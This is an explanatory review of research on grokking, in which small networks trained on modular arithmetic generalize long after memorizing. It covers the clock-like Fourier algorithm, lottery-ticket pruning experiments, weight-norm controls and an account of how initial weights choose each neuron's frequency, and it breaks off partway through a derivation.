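# Does initialization decide when a neural network groks and which algorithm it learns?

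## Grokking, modular addition and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them slightly at each step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of training examples. A separate set of test examples, not used in training, shows whether the network has learned the general rule. Training and test accuracy usually rise more or less together. In a grokking run, the network gets every training example right while its test accuracy is still close to chance. Test accuracy stays there for thousands of steps, then climbs to nearly perfect.

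Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect in small transformers, the type of network that underlies current language models. They trained on part of the table of an arithmetic operation and tested on the rest. Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

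Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can generalize thousands of steps apart and end with different internal solutions. One family of explanations is based on initialization, the random weights a network has before training. These explanations use terms from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which grew out of research on shrinking networks. Researchers usually test them on modular addition, because they can describe in detail what a network trained on that task computes.

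### One run

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, and five hours after ten o'clock is three. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs (a, b). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. Each training step used the whole training set and included weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly.

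By about step 1,400 the network had memorized its training pairs. Test accuracy stayed low until roughly step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

Memorization time and generalization time summarize such a curve. They are the steps at which training and test accuracy, respectively, first pass a set threshold. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) sets the threshold at 95% for modular arithmetic and measures the delay as the ratio of the two times. Judging roughly from the curves, that ratio is about seven for the addition run and close to a thousand for the division run.

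Generalization time is a late marker of learning, because a solution can be well under way thousands of steps before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues tracked the parts of the network's output that belong to its final method and found that they improved from about step 1,400 onward, while test accuracy was still flat. Test accuracy jumped once weight decay had begun to remove the memorized answers.

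### Adding on a circle

The network learns a method that works like a clock. The numbers 0 to p − 1 sit around a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn returns to the same point, so the result is the sum modulo p. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. Consecutive numbers are next to each other when k = 1, and the sequence goes around the circle twice when k = 2. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images, so an odd prime p has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 56 when p = 113.

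For one frequency the calculation has three stages.

1. The network turns a into the pair $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, and b likewise. This is the embedding.
2. It combines the pairs through the angle-addition identities. Write x for the angle $w_k a$ and y for the angle $w_k b$, so that x + y is $w_k(a+b)$. Then:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

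3. It gives every candidate answer c the score

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

When c is the right answer, the angle in that score is a whole number of turns, so the cosine takes its maximum value, 1. For prime p, every other candidate scores less.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which leaves 1. At k = 1 the number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The scores at all three frequencies are:

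| Candidate c | Distance from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. The closest wrong answers are 0 and 2 at k = 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2, and 3 and 6 at k = 3. When the three frequencies are added, each wrong answer's high score at one frequency is offset by its low scores at the other two, and the lead grows to 3.5, about three times as much per frequency.

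At p = 113, a single frequency separates the candidates far less well. With k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full cycle. Frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990, which rules it out. But both frequencies give high scores to a candidate off by 16 (0.994 and 0.961), so another frequency, such as 52, is needed to lower its score. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, connect this to weight decay, because using several frequencies together lowers the loss without the larger weights that weight decay would penalize.

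Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. Deleting any one frequency from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they repeated the run with four more seeds, all four networks used the same method on other frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. All five runs had finished memorizing by about step 1,400 but generalized at different times.

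The number of frequencies also depends on the kind of network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a simpler network with one hidden layer of neurons, each of which squares its input, and wrote down by hand a set of weights that solves the task. Each neuron has one frequency and three phases (offsets that shift its wave), one for each of its two inputs and one for its output. The two input phases must add up to the output phase so that the useful waves from many neurons reinforce one another at the right answer and the rest largely cancel. This solution uses all the available frequencies. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that, among sufficiently wide networks of this type, those that give the right answer the largest possible lead have one frequency per neuron, have phases that add up in this way,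 and use every frequency. Transformers use fewer, three to eight according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

The circle also explains why division groks like addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime p is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so multiplication without zero is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabelled. Power and colleagues pointed this out in 2022, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 had learned this relabelled addition.

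### Pruning and rewinding

Engineers could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but a network that small did worse if they trained it from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that a small network could train well if each of its weights started at the value it had when the large network's training began.

1. Give a network random starting weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy.
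2. Train it.
3. Remove a chosen share of the weights, taking those with the smallest absolute values (magnitude pruning). A list of zeros and ones, the mask m, records which weights stay.
4. Rewind: return the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$. The result is the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, where the symbol stands for multiplying entry by entry.
5. Train the subnetwork alone, with the mask fixed, and compare it with the full network.

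Pruning a network over several rounds instead of all at once produces smaller subnetworks that still work. A subnetwork is a winning ticket if it reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

On handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) 38% sooner than the full network did. A control network with the same mask but new random weights took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and ended half a percentage point less accurate, so the mask alone could not explain the result. The control results were less clear on small colour photographs, where two of the three networks kept or improved their accuracy with new weights at moderate pruning. In those cases, the pattern of connections seems to have helped somewhat on its own.

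Rewinding pruned networks to their initial weights does not always work. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that pruned subnetworks reach full accuracy only when rewound to a point where training is stable to its own noise, such as the random order of the data. Small digit-recognition networks are stable from initialization, but large image networks become stable only after some training, so researchers in later work often rewind to an early step instead of step zero.

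### Three claims with the same name

Frankle and Carbin tested a claim about trainability. In their notation, a full network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with test accuracy a. They hypothesized that some mask m exists for which the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, trained alone, reaches its own lowest validation loss at a step j′ ≤ j with test accuracy a′ ≥ a, while keeping far fewer weights. The subnetwork need not perform well on the task before training.

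The strong lottery ticket claim drops the training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, looked for subnetworks that perform well with every weight still at its random value. Their algorithm, edge-popup, attaches a score to each weight and runs the network with only the top-scoring share in each layer. For the weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron u to neuron v, the score changes by

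$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} \, Z_u \, w_{uv}$$

where L is the loss, $I_v$ the total input to v, $Z_u$ the output of u, and α the step size. The product $Z_u w_{uv}$ is what the connection adds to v's input, or would add if it were switched on. When that contribution pushes the input in the direction that lowers the loss, the score rises. Switched-off connections get updates too, so they can return. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the algorithm found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 (both are standard image networks) and was smaller.

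Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple reason to expect such subnetworks. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none is good enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which shrinks as the network gets wider because S grows enormously with width. This is only an intuition because subnetworks overlap, though others have since proved versions of the claim. A good subnetwork may still be hard to find. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) reports that edge-popup's mean accuracies on small datasets were noticeably below those of ordinary training.

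The looser version circulates on internet forums. According to LessWrong's short encyclopedia entry *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, most of a network's performance comes from subnetworks that approximate the final solution from the start, and training increases their weight while reducing that of the rest. Frankle and Carbin made a milder claim about ordinary training, that it finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, and labelled it an untested conjecture. Flint (2021), in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduces the original hypothesis and this conjecture separately, but then follows common usage and calls the conjecture the "Lottery Ticket Hypothesis". Flint agrees that the original experiments do not imply the forum version. A comment under the post describes the shared idea as "a selection process rather than a construction process".

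In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) doubts that the stronger forum version can hold for large networks, and the discussion below the post shows why strong tickets do not remove that doubt. A strong ticket for recognizing dogs, for example, works only after the mask has disconnected everything else. Inside the full network, its neurons do not respond to dogs in particular, so there is no evident reason for training to favour them. In one thought experiment from the thread, a network has so many parallel connections of different strengths between every two neurons that a suitable mask could turn it into any circuit. Few people would say that such a network already contains the solution to a task. Learning a mask is a form of training, and part of the solution can come from the mask.

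The forum version seems more plausible for small networks on modular addition, because the parts in question are so simple. Random weights contain a little of every frequency. Nanda and colleagues speculate in an appendix that a new network holds many faint, partial circuits on top of one another, and that training pushes the useful ones consistently in one direction while its pushes on the useless ones average out to nothing. They also consider a random walk, in which the weights drift until a half-formed circuit happens to appear. They think this is insufficient alone, given the steady hidden progress before the jump, but suspect that it contributes. A reader of the earlier forum post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* asked how the two accounts differ, since on both of them progress speeds up once weak versions of all the parts exist. The difference is that on the lottery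 account these weak versions are already in the starting weights, while on the random-walk account they arise from noise during training.

Prune-and-rewind experiments on grokking give only indirect evidence about the role of initialization. Minegishi and colleagues take the pruning mask after the network has generalized (a "grokked ticket"), so it contains information from the whole training run.

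### What can differ between two runs

A seed can fix several things at once:

- the initial weights;
- the data split, meaning which pairs go into the training set and which into the test set;
- the batch order, if each step uses only part of the training set.

Some training methods draw further random numbers, for example to choose which neurons to switch off. A program may draw all its random numbers from one seed or use a separate seed for each purpose, so saying that results "vary by seed" is ambiguous unless the experimenter specifies which setup was used.

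Power and colleagues drew a random training set for each run and used batches of at most 512 examples. Nanda and colleagues used the full training set at every step, so batch order could not vary. Their five runs still generalized at different times and used different frequencies. Some combination of starting weights, data split and rounding must therefore be enough to cause differences between runs, even without shuffled batches.

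Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split large sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so two runs with identical seeds can give increasingly different results unless the programmer forces a fixed order. Low precision can also change training more visibly. When Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss less precisely, many small gradients (the values used to adjust each weight) rounded to zero, and a one-layer network began to show slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the training loss.

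### Whether, when and which

An explanation of grokking may be about whether a network generalizes, when it does, or which solution it reaches.

Whether a network groks depends largely on the settings of the experiment. With p = 113, Nanda and colleagues' transformers never generalized within 40,000 steps when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, and generalized without delay when trained on 60% or more. With p = 53, they failed to generalize at the usual weight decay but succeeded at five times that strength. The same group saw no grokking without some form of regularization, such as weight decay, which pushes a network toward simpler solutions. Gromov's simpler network grokked without any, so whether regularization is needed depends on the type of network.

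All five seeds at p = 113 grokked, but they differed in when they did so and in what they learned. "When" refers mainly to generalization time, since memorization time hardly varied between seeds. "Which algorithm" can mean the particular frequencies, their number, or the way the network combines its angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second way to combine them, the "pizza", in addition to the "clock" that Nanda and colleagues described. Evidence on one of these questions does not carry over to another. For example, the starting weights could completely determine a network's frequencies while weight decay determines how long it takes to generalize. Similarly, a single lucky subnetwork could speed up a run without affecting the method the network ends up using.

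## The view that finding a good subnetwork ends the delay

According to one lottery-ticket account, a network that has memorized its training data generalizes late because training takes time to find a good structure, meaning a good set of connections to use. Minegishi and colleagues built this account around grokked tickets, which they make by training a network until it generalizes, pruning its smallest weights and rewinding the rest to their initial values. They released a first version of their paper in 2023 and published the final one in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

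If missing structure causes the delay, a network that starts training with the right structure should generalize about as soon as it fits its training data. Shrinking the weights or removing some at random should not have the same effect. On this view, weight decay helps by removing connections until a good subnetwork remains, so a network that starts with that subnetwork should not need weight decay.

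Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) had earlier linked grokking to a sparse subnetwork in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. They trained networks on sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few particular bits of a long input contain an odd number of ones. As the networks grokked, the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly while those of the others slowly shrank, until the few determined the network's predictions. Merrill and colleagues observed this subnetwork during ordinary training, while Minegishi and colleagues tested more directly whether a subnetwork matters by cutting it out and training it alone.

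### The grokked ticket

The main experiment uses addition modulo 67, which has 4,489 possible pairs. Minegishi and colleagues trained on 40% of them, about 1,796, and tested on the rest. Their network replaces each input number with a list of 500 adjustable values (its embedding), adds the two lists, and passes the sum through a hidden layer of 48 neurons:

$$\text{softmax}\big(\sigma((E_a + E_b)\,W_{in})\,W_{out}\,W_{unemb}\big)$$

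Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings and each W is a table of weights. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. Because the network adds the embeddings, it gives the same output for (3, 5) and (5, 3). A network that has only memorized the training pairs should therefore already get about 40% of the test pairs right, the ones whose reverse is in the training set.

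Minegishi and colleagues used AdamW as the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. Once the network had generalized, they pruned 60% of its weights to make the ticket, then trained the ticket alone. Training times are in epochs, or passes through the training set.

The ticket's test accuracy rose at almost the same time as the full network's training accuracy had. In an early version of the paper, the full network took 21,497 epochs to generalize, using a threshold of 90%, and the ticket took 566, which is 38 times faster. The full network had memorized its training data by about epoch 400, so it took roughly 50 times as long to generalize as to memorize. A ratio close to 1 would mean no delay. The ratio alone can mislead because slower memorization also lowers it, but here the generalization time itself fell steeply.

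The speed-up occurs at several pruning rates. In the final version of the paper, the delay was shortest when about 70% of the weights were removed. In the early version, generalization was fastest at 50%, and was also faster than in the full network at 10%, 30% and 70%. At 90% the network no longer generalized, perhaps because too few weights remained to carry out the calculation.

The epoch at which the mask is taken matters much more. Masks from before about epoch 25,000 did not lead to full generalization, even though Minegishi and colleagues rewound the weights to the same starting values each time. The early version compares masks from epochs 2,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 28,000, and only the last gives a grokked ticket. This fits the claim that memorizing networks lack the right structure. It also means that obtaining the ticket requires first training a network through the delay.

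### Smaller weights, fewer weights and dead neurons

Whichever connections it keeps, a pruned network has fewer weights than the full one, and their total size is smaller. Either difference might explain the speed-up, and the total size of the weights was already a leading explanation of grokking.

To test size, Minegishi and colleagues shrank a full network until its starting weights had the same total size as the ticket's. They used two measures of size. The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For either norm they calculated the ratio

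$$r = \frac{\lVert m \odot \theta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \theta_0 \rVert}$$

and multiplied every starting weight of the full network by it. If a mask that keeps 40% of the weights takes no account of their starting sizes, r is about 0.40 for the L1 norm and 0.63 for the L2 norm. The early version reports these generalization times:

| Network | Epochs to 90% test accuracy | Compared with the full network |
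|---|---|---|
| Full network | 21,497 | |
| Full network, L1 norm matched to the ticket | 15,364 | 1.4 times faster |
| Full network, L2 norm matched to the ticket | 9,659 | 2.2 times faster |
| Subnetwork chosen before training | 35,297 | 1.6 times slower |
| Grokked ticket | 566 | 38 times faster |

Smaller starting weights that matched the ticket's L2 norm more than halved the generalization time, but the ticket was still 17 times faster than the network with the matched norm. During training, all these networks settled at similar L2 norms but different L1 norms. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight norm is not enough to explain the delay.

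To test sparsity, they compared the ticket with equally sparse networks that they had pruned before training. One method removed weights at random. Three others gave each weight a score of the form

$$S(\theta) = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} \odot \theta$$

and kept the weights with the highest scores. In SNIP, R is the training loss, and the size of the score estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. GraSP replaces the simple gradient with one that also takes account of the loss surface's curvature, in order to keep the gradients flowing after pruning. SynFlow uses no data at all. Its R adds up the strength of every path from input to output, so a weight scores highly when it lies on strong paths.

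All three methods produced networks that generalized more slowly than the full network, and some did worse than random pruning. Therefore, sparsity alone does not remove the delay, and the wrong sparse structure can lengthen it. The comparison also gives a little evidence about initialization, since none of the methods found a good subnetwork from the starting weights.

In the trained network, the weights leading into some neurons had all shrunk to zero. These dead neurons accounted for 18.75% of the connections, or 9 of the 48 neurons. Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the ticket was fast only because its mask removed them and left a smaller network to train. When they removed only the dead neurons, generalization did not speed up. When they restored those neurons and kept the rest of the mask, the network was almost as fast as the ticket, so the benefit came from the pattern of connections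 among the active neurons.

### How the structure changes during training

If finding a structure ends the delay, the set of large weights should change around the time when test accuracy rises. Minegishi and colleagues made masks at successive points in training and measured how much they differed, using the Jaccard distance:

$$d(m_1, m_2) = 1 - \frac{|m_1 \cap m_2|}{|m_1 \cup m_2|}$$

The numerator counts the weights that both masks keep, and the denominator counts the weights that at least one of them keeps. The distance ranges from 0 for identical masks to 1 for masks with no weight in common. Two unrelated masks that each keep a random 40% of the weights share about 16% of all the weights and together cover 64%, so their distance is about 0.75.

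The masks changed rapidly as test accuracy improved. The early version of the paper instead compared each mask with the finished ticket's mask and found that their overlap grew in every layer as test accuracy rose.

A second measure connects the masks with the periodic method that networks use for modular addition. For each hidden neuron, Minegishi and colleagues took the combined weights from the 67 possible inputs and broke them down into frequencies. The average Fourier entropy of the K = 48 neurons is

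$$H = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{k} F_i(k)\,\log F_i(k)$$

where $F_i(k)$ is the share of frequency k in neuron i. A neuron with a single frequency has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over all 33 frequencies has an entropy of log 33, or about 3.5. Low entropy therefore means that each neuron has specialized.

In the full network, entropy fell as test accuracy rose. Plots of its neurons showed no clear frequency at initialization or epoch 2,000, but most neurons had one by epoch 30,000. In the ticket, entropy fell much sooner, and its neurons already looked periodic at epoch 2,000. The ticket's masks also had periodic patterns, unlike those from random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. A mask from a trained network thus contains part of the solution. If a neuron keeps only its connections to inputs at regular intervals, its weights are partly periodic before training starts, whatever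 their values.

Minegishi and colleagues also treated the pruned network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines. As test accuracy rose, the average number of steps between two points increased and the points formed fewer tight clusters. Both measures then levelled off. These measurements show the network becoming sparser, but not which change matters for generalization.

Measurements of this kind don't by themselves show whether a structure that changes at the same time as test accuracy is a cause of generalization, a result of it, or neither. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) examined this problem for another structural measure, effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix acts. Other researchers had seen effective rank fall around the time of grokking and suggested that the fall drives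 grokking.

Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with 30 seeds. All 30 networks memorized within 250 steps, and 29 reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of a key matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after the network reached that accuracy, however late it did so. Forcing low rank from the start did not speed up grokking. Limiting the rank of the matrix that leads into the hidden neurons left the average generalization time unchanged or lengthened it, and limiting the rank of the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

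Their choice of control also changed the conclusion. They limited a matrix's rank by writing it as the product of two thinner matrices, and this factoring alone alters how a network trains. The low-rank network could have seemed to grok sooner if compared with an ordinary network. The proper comparison was a full-rank network with the same factored form.

The Jaccard measurements raise the same doubt about cause and effect, but using the grokked ticket is an intervention, and it sped up generalization. The two findings are compatible because a limit on rank restricts how many directions a network can use without specifying which ones, much as random pruning removes connections without regard to their use. Neither helps on modular addition, but a mask that keeps particular connections does.

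Networks do not always have to find their final subnetwork before they can generalize. *MINAR* (2026) shows this on another task, using a network trained to imitate the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths through a graph. Training included an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero. The full network performed well on test data after about 1,000 epochs, but the weights that would eventually form its sparse circuit did not do so on their own until about epoch 3,000. Regularization therefore condensed a solution that already worked. The result does not contradict the ticket experiments, because this network had no grokking delay.

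### Weight decay and edge-popup as searches for structure

If weight decay helps only by finding a good structure, a good ticket should not need it. Minegishi and colleagues trained tickets without weight decay, raising the pruning rate from 80% to 90% in steps of one percentage point. The highest rate that still gave full generalization was 81%. They conclude that weight decay is essential for finding a good structure but redundant afterwards.

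The mask in this experiment came from a run with strong weight decay, so weight decay still influenced the ticket. The mask also holds 81% of the weights at zero throughout training, which is itself a severe form of regularization. The experiment shows that the mask can replace weight decay, but not that weight decay's only role was to help find the mask.

Other work supports part of this picture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes weight decay as pruning leftover noise after memorization and refining what remains into a sparse set of frequencies. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) induced grokking with regularization that favours sparse or low-rank weights, and found that the L2 norm often grew while the network generalized. Ordinary weight decay is therefore only one of several kinds of regularization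 that can end the delay.

Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorized its training data and used edge-popup to learn which weights to keep, without changing their values. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay. Selecting the right weights was therefore enough to recover most of a generalizing solution from the memorizing network.

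This run starts from trained weights, not from initialization. The early version of the paper reports both starting points, in networks of the standard width and in networks 4, 8 and 16 times as wide, with edge-popup removing 60% of the weights. Edge-popup reached a generalizing solution at every width when it started from the weights at epoch 400, after memorization, but it failed in the narrower networks when it started from random weights. In those networks, the first 400 epochs of training supplied something edge-popup could not find in the initial weights, even though test accuracy was still low at epoch 400.

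The experiment shows that a network can go from memorization to 92% test accuracy solely by switching weights off. Switching a weight off has the same effect on the network's calculation as setting it to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that structure and weight values are separate factors. Ordinary training can also change the size and sign of every weight, and it probably improves test accuracy partly through those changes.

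### Other tasks and networks

Grokked tickets also sped up generalization in a one-layer transformer with one attention head and 128 hidden neurons, again on addition modulo 67. The ticket generalized faster than full networks with the same starting L1 or L2 norm. On the simpler network, Minegishi and colleagues repeated the test with subtraction, multiplication and $a^2 + b^2$, all modulo 67, and the ticket was faster each time. When they gave the examples random labels, which left no rule to learn, test accuracy stayed at chance.

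Outside modular arithmetic, they found a similar speed-up in a four-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also checked the structural measure on sparse parity and polynomial regression (predicting the values of a polynomial). On both tasks, the masks changed as the networks began to generalize.

The main comparisons use three seeds for reproducibility. Three seeds are enough to make a 38-fold difference convincing, but too few to show how much tickets vary across initializations. The experiments compare a ticket with the full network it came from and were not designed to explain why one seed groks thousands of epochs before another.

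### Is structure the only explanation left?

The argument for structure is partly by elimination. Networks with the same weight norm or the same sparsity as the ticket do not match its speed, so the choice of connections must be responsible. That conclusion depends on how well the controls rule out other explanations.

The norm control sets the size of the weights once, at the start of training. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that a single adjustment has little effect. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 59 and measured the L2 norm at which it normally grokked. Rescaling the weights once, to between 70% and 130% of that value, left the generalization time within about 15% of normal, because training soon pulled the norm back. Starting from small weights and then training freely did not speed up grokking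 either. Holding the norm fixed at every step had a far larger effect, with generalization taking 7.3 times as long at 115% of the normal value as at 90%.

The mask, by contrast, keeps 60% of the weights at zero throughout training, so the ticket's norm can diverge from that of a full network that started with the same norm. A stricter control would hold the full network to the ticket's norm for the whole run. Minegishi and colleagues' result rules out the idea that a small starting norm is sufficient, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that the norm during training determines how long the delay lasts.

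In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) did control the norm throughout training, while supplying structure without a mask. He trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and added a second loss that pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group. Some runs used the true groups, made up of pairs with the same value of a + b. Others grouped pairs by a − b, which calls for the same periodic features in a different combination. A third set used random groups of matching sizes, which a network can only memorize.

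Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 runs with the true groups generalized, as did 14 of 15 with the subtraction groups and none of 20 with random groups. The second loss had also made the total weight norm two to three times larger. Howe therefore recorded the norm at every epoch of runs with the true groups and imposed the same sequence of norms on ordinary training. None of those 15 runs generalized, so the norm could not account for the successes, and the content of the added structure mattered.

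But supplying the right structure did not reliably end the delay. All ten ordinary runs in the same study generalized, compared with 22 of the 30 runs with the true groups. The fastest run with the true groups took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training with the same seed, but the typical gain was small at the strongest setting and absent at the weaker ones. Holding the weight norm low, with no information about the task's structure, made grokking a median of 8.6 times faster. This makes it hard to maintain that only structure matters.

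Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, came closest to independently rerunning the ticket experiment. They used a small one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs for training and five seeds. For the lottery ticket, they trained the network for 10,000 epochs, pruned it and restored the original starting weights. Their alternative, which they call a Bayesian ticket, used fresh random weights and no pruning. They added a penalty that steered attention, which determines the input positions a transformer draws on, toward the positions of a and b.

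The networks with the attention penalty generalized as early as the lottery tickets or earlier. Hidajat and colleagues attribute this to how the gradient changes after memorization. Once a network has memorized its examples, its loss is close to zero, and the gradient that would correct its attention almost disappears until weight decay has eroded the memorized answers. The penalty does not shrink with the loss, so it keeps correcting the attention during the plateau.

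Structure alone was not enough in their experiments either. With ideal attention and no control of the weight norm, the network improved but did not generalize fully. When they kept the norm in a suitable range but forced attention onto irrelevant positions, test accuracy stayed at chance. But their explanation cannot account for the original ticket result, because Minegishi and colleagues' main network has no attention. It always adds the embeddings of a and b with equal weight, and it still groks late.

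A delay can also disappear when a network receives useful weight values instead of a mask. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes GrokTransfer, which trains a small network first and copies its embedding into a larger one. On modular addition, the larger network then reached near-perfect test accuracy with very little delay, while keeping all its connections. Like the pruning masks, the embedding worked only if it came from a network that had already grokked. Both the mask and the embedding carry information from a finished solution into a new run, so the speed-up from a mask does not show that ordinary training spends its time choosing connections.

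## The view that each neuron's starting weights choose its frequency

Another lottery-ticket account is about each neuron's starting weights, so it needs no mask from a finished run. In a trained modular addition network, each neuron's weights usually follow a single wave, so the neuron works at one frequency. Before training, its random weights contain a little of every frequency. He, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) argue in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that these frequencies compete within the neuron and that the starting weights determine which one becomes largest.

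On this view, the frequency a neuron learns depends on how large each frequency is in its starting weights and how well that frequency's phases in the input and output weights match. Both can be measured before the first training step.

### One neuron as a sum of waves

Each hidden neuron has a list θ of p input weights, one for each number, and a list ξ of p output weights, one for each candidate answer. Given the inputs x and y, the neuron adds

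$$\xi[j]\,\sigma(\theta[x]+\theta[y])$$

to the score of answer j. Both inputs use the same list θ. The activation function σ squares its input in the theory, while most of the experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

Any list of p numbers is exactly equal to a constant plus (p − 1)/2 waves, one for each frequency:

$$\theta[j] = a_0 + \sum_k a_k\cos(w_k j+\phi_k)$$

$$\xi[j] = b_0 + \sum_k b_k\cos(w_k j+\psi_k)$$

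The magnitudes $a_k$ and $b_k$ give the size of each wave, and the phases $\phi_k$ and $\psi_k$ give its offset. The phase misalignment is

$$D_k = 2\phi_k-\psi_k$$

measured around the circle. A misalignment of 0 is a perfect match, and π is the worst case.

The factor of two comes from squaring. For one frequency, the square of θ[x] + θ[y] contains the product

$$\cos(wx+\phi)\cos(wy+\phi) = \tfrac12\cos(w(x+y)+2\phi)+\tfrac12\cos(w(x-y))$$

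The first term on the right has phase 2φ and depends on x and y only through their sum, which is what the network needs. The neuron raises the score of the right answer if its output weights also have phase 2φ, and lowers it if their phase is half a turn away.

### The early-training equations

If all the weights start small, at a scale κ, every score is close to zero and the network gives each answer a probability of about 1/p. While this holds, the gradient for one neuron depends only on that neuron's own weights, because the other neurons barely affect the probabilities.

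Within a neuron, the frequencies do not affect one another either. Training changes the output weight for answer j according to the neuron's total activation over all pairs (x, y) whose sum is j. The activation is a square, so it contains products of waves at different frequencies, but these products add up to exactly zero as x runs through all p numbers and y = j − x. This cancellation requires the complete addition table, so if some pairs are missing from the training set, the frequencies can influence one another.

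What remains is a push of size $p\,a_k^2$ on the output weights, in the shape of a wave with phase $2\phi_k$. A similar calculation gives a push of size $2p\,a_k b_k$ on the input weights, with phase $\psi_k-\phi_k$. The part of each push that matches the existing wave changes its magnitude, and the rest rotates its phase. For a single frequency, with the subscript dropped and a prime for the rate of change during training:

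$$a' = 2p\,ab\cos D$$

$$b' = p\,a^2\cos D$$

$$D' = -p\left(4b+\frac{a^2}{b}\right)\sin D$$

He et al. print a minus sign before $a^2/b$ in two equations in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix gives a plus sign. Only the plus sign is consistent with their proofs that $a^2-2b^2$ and $a^2 b\sin D$ are constant.

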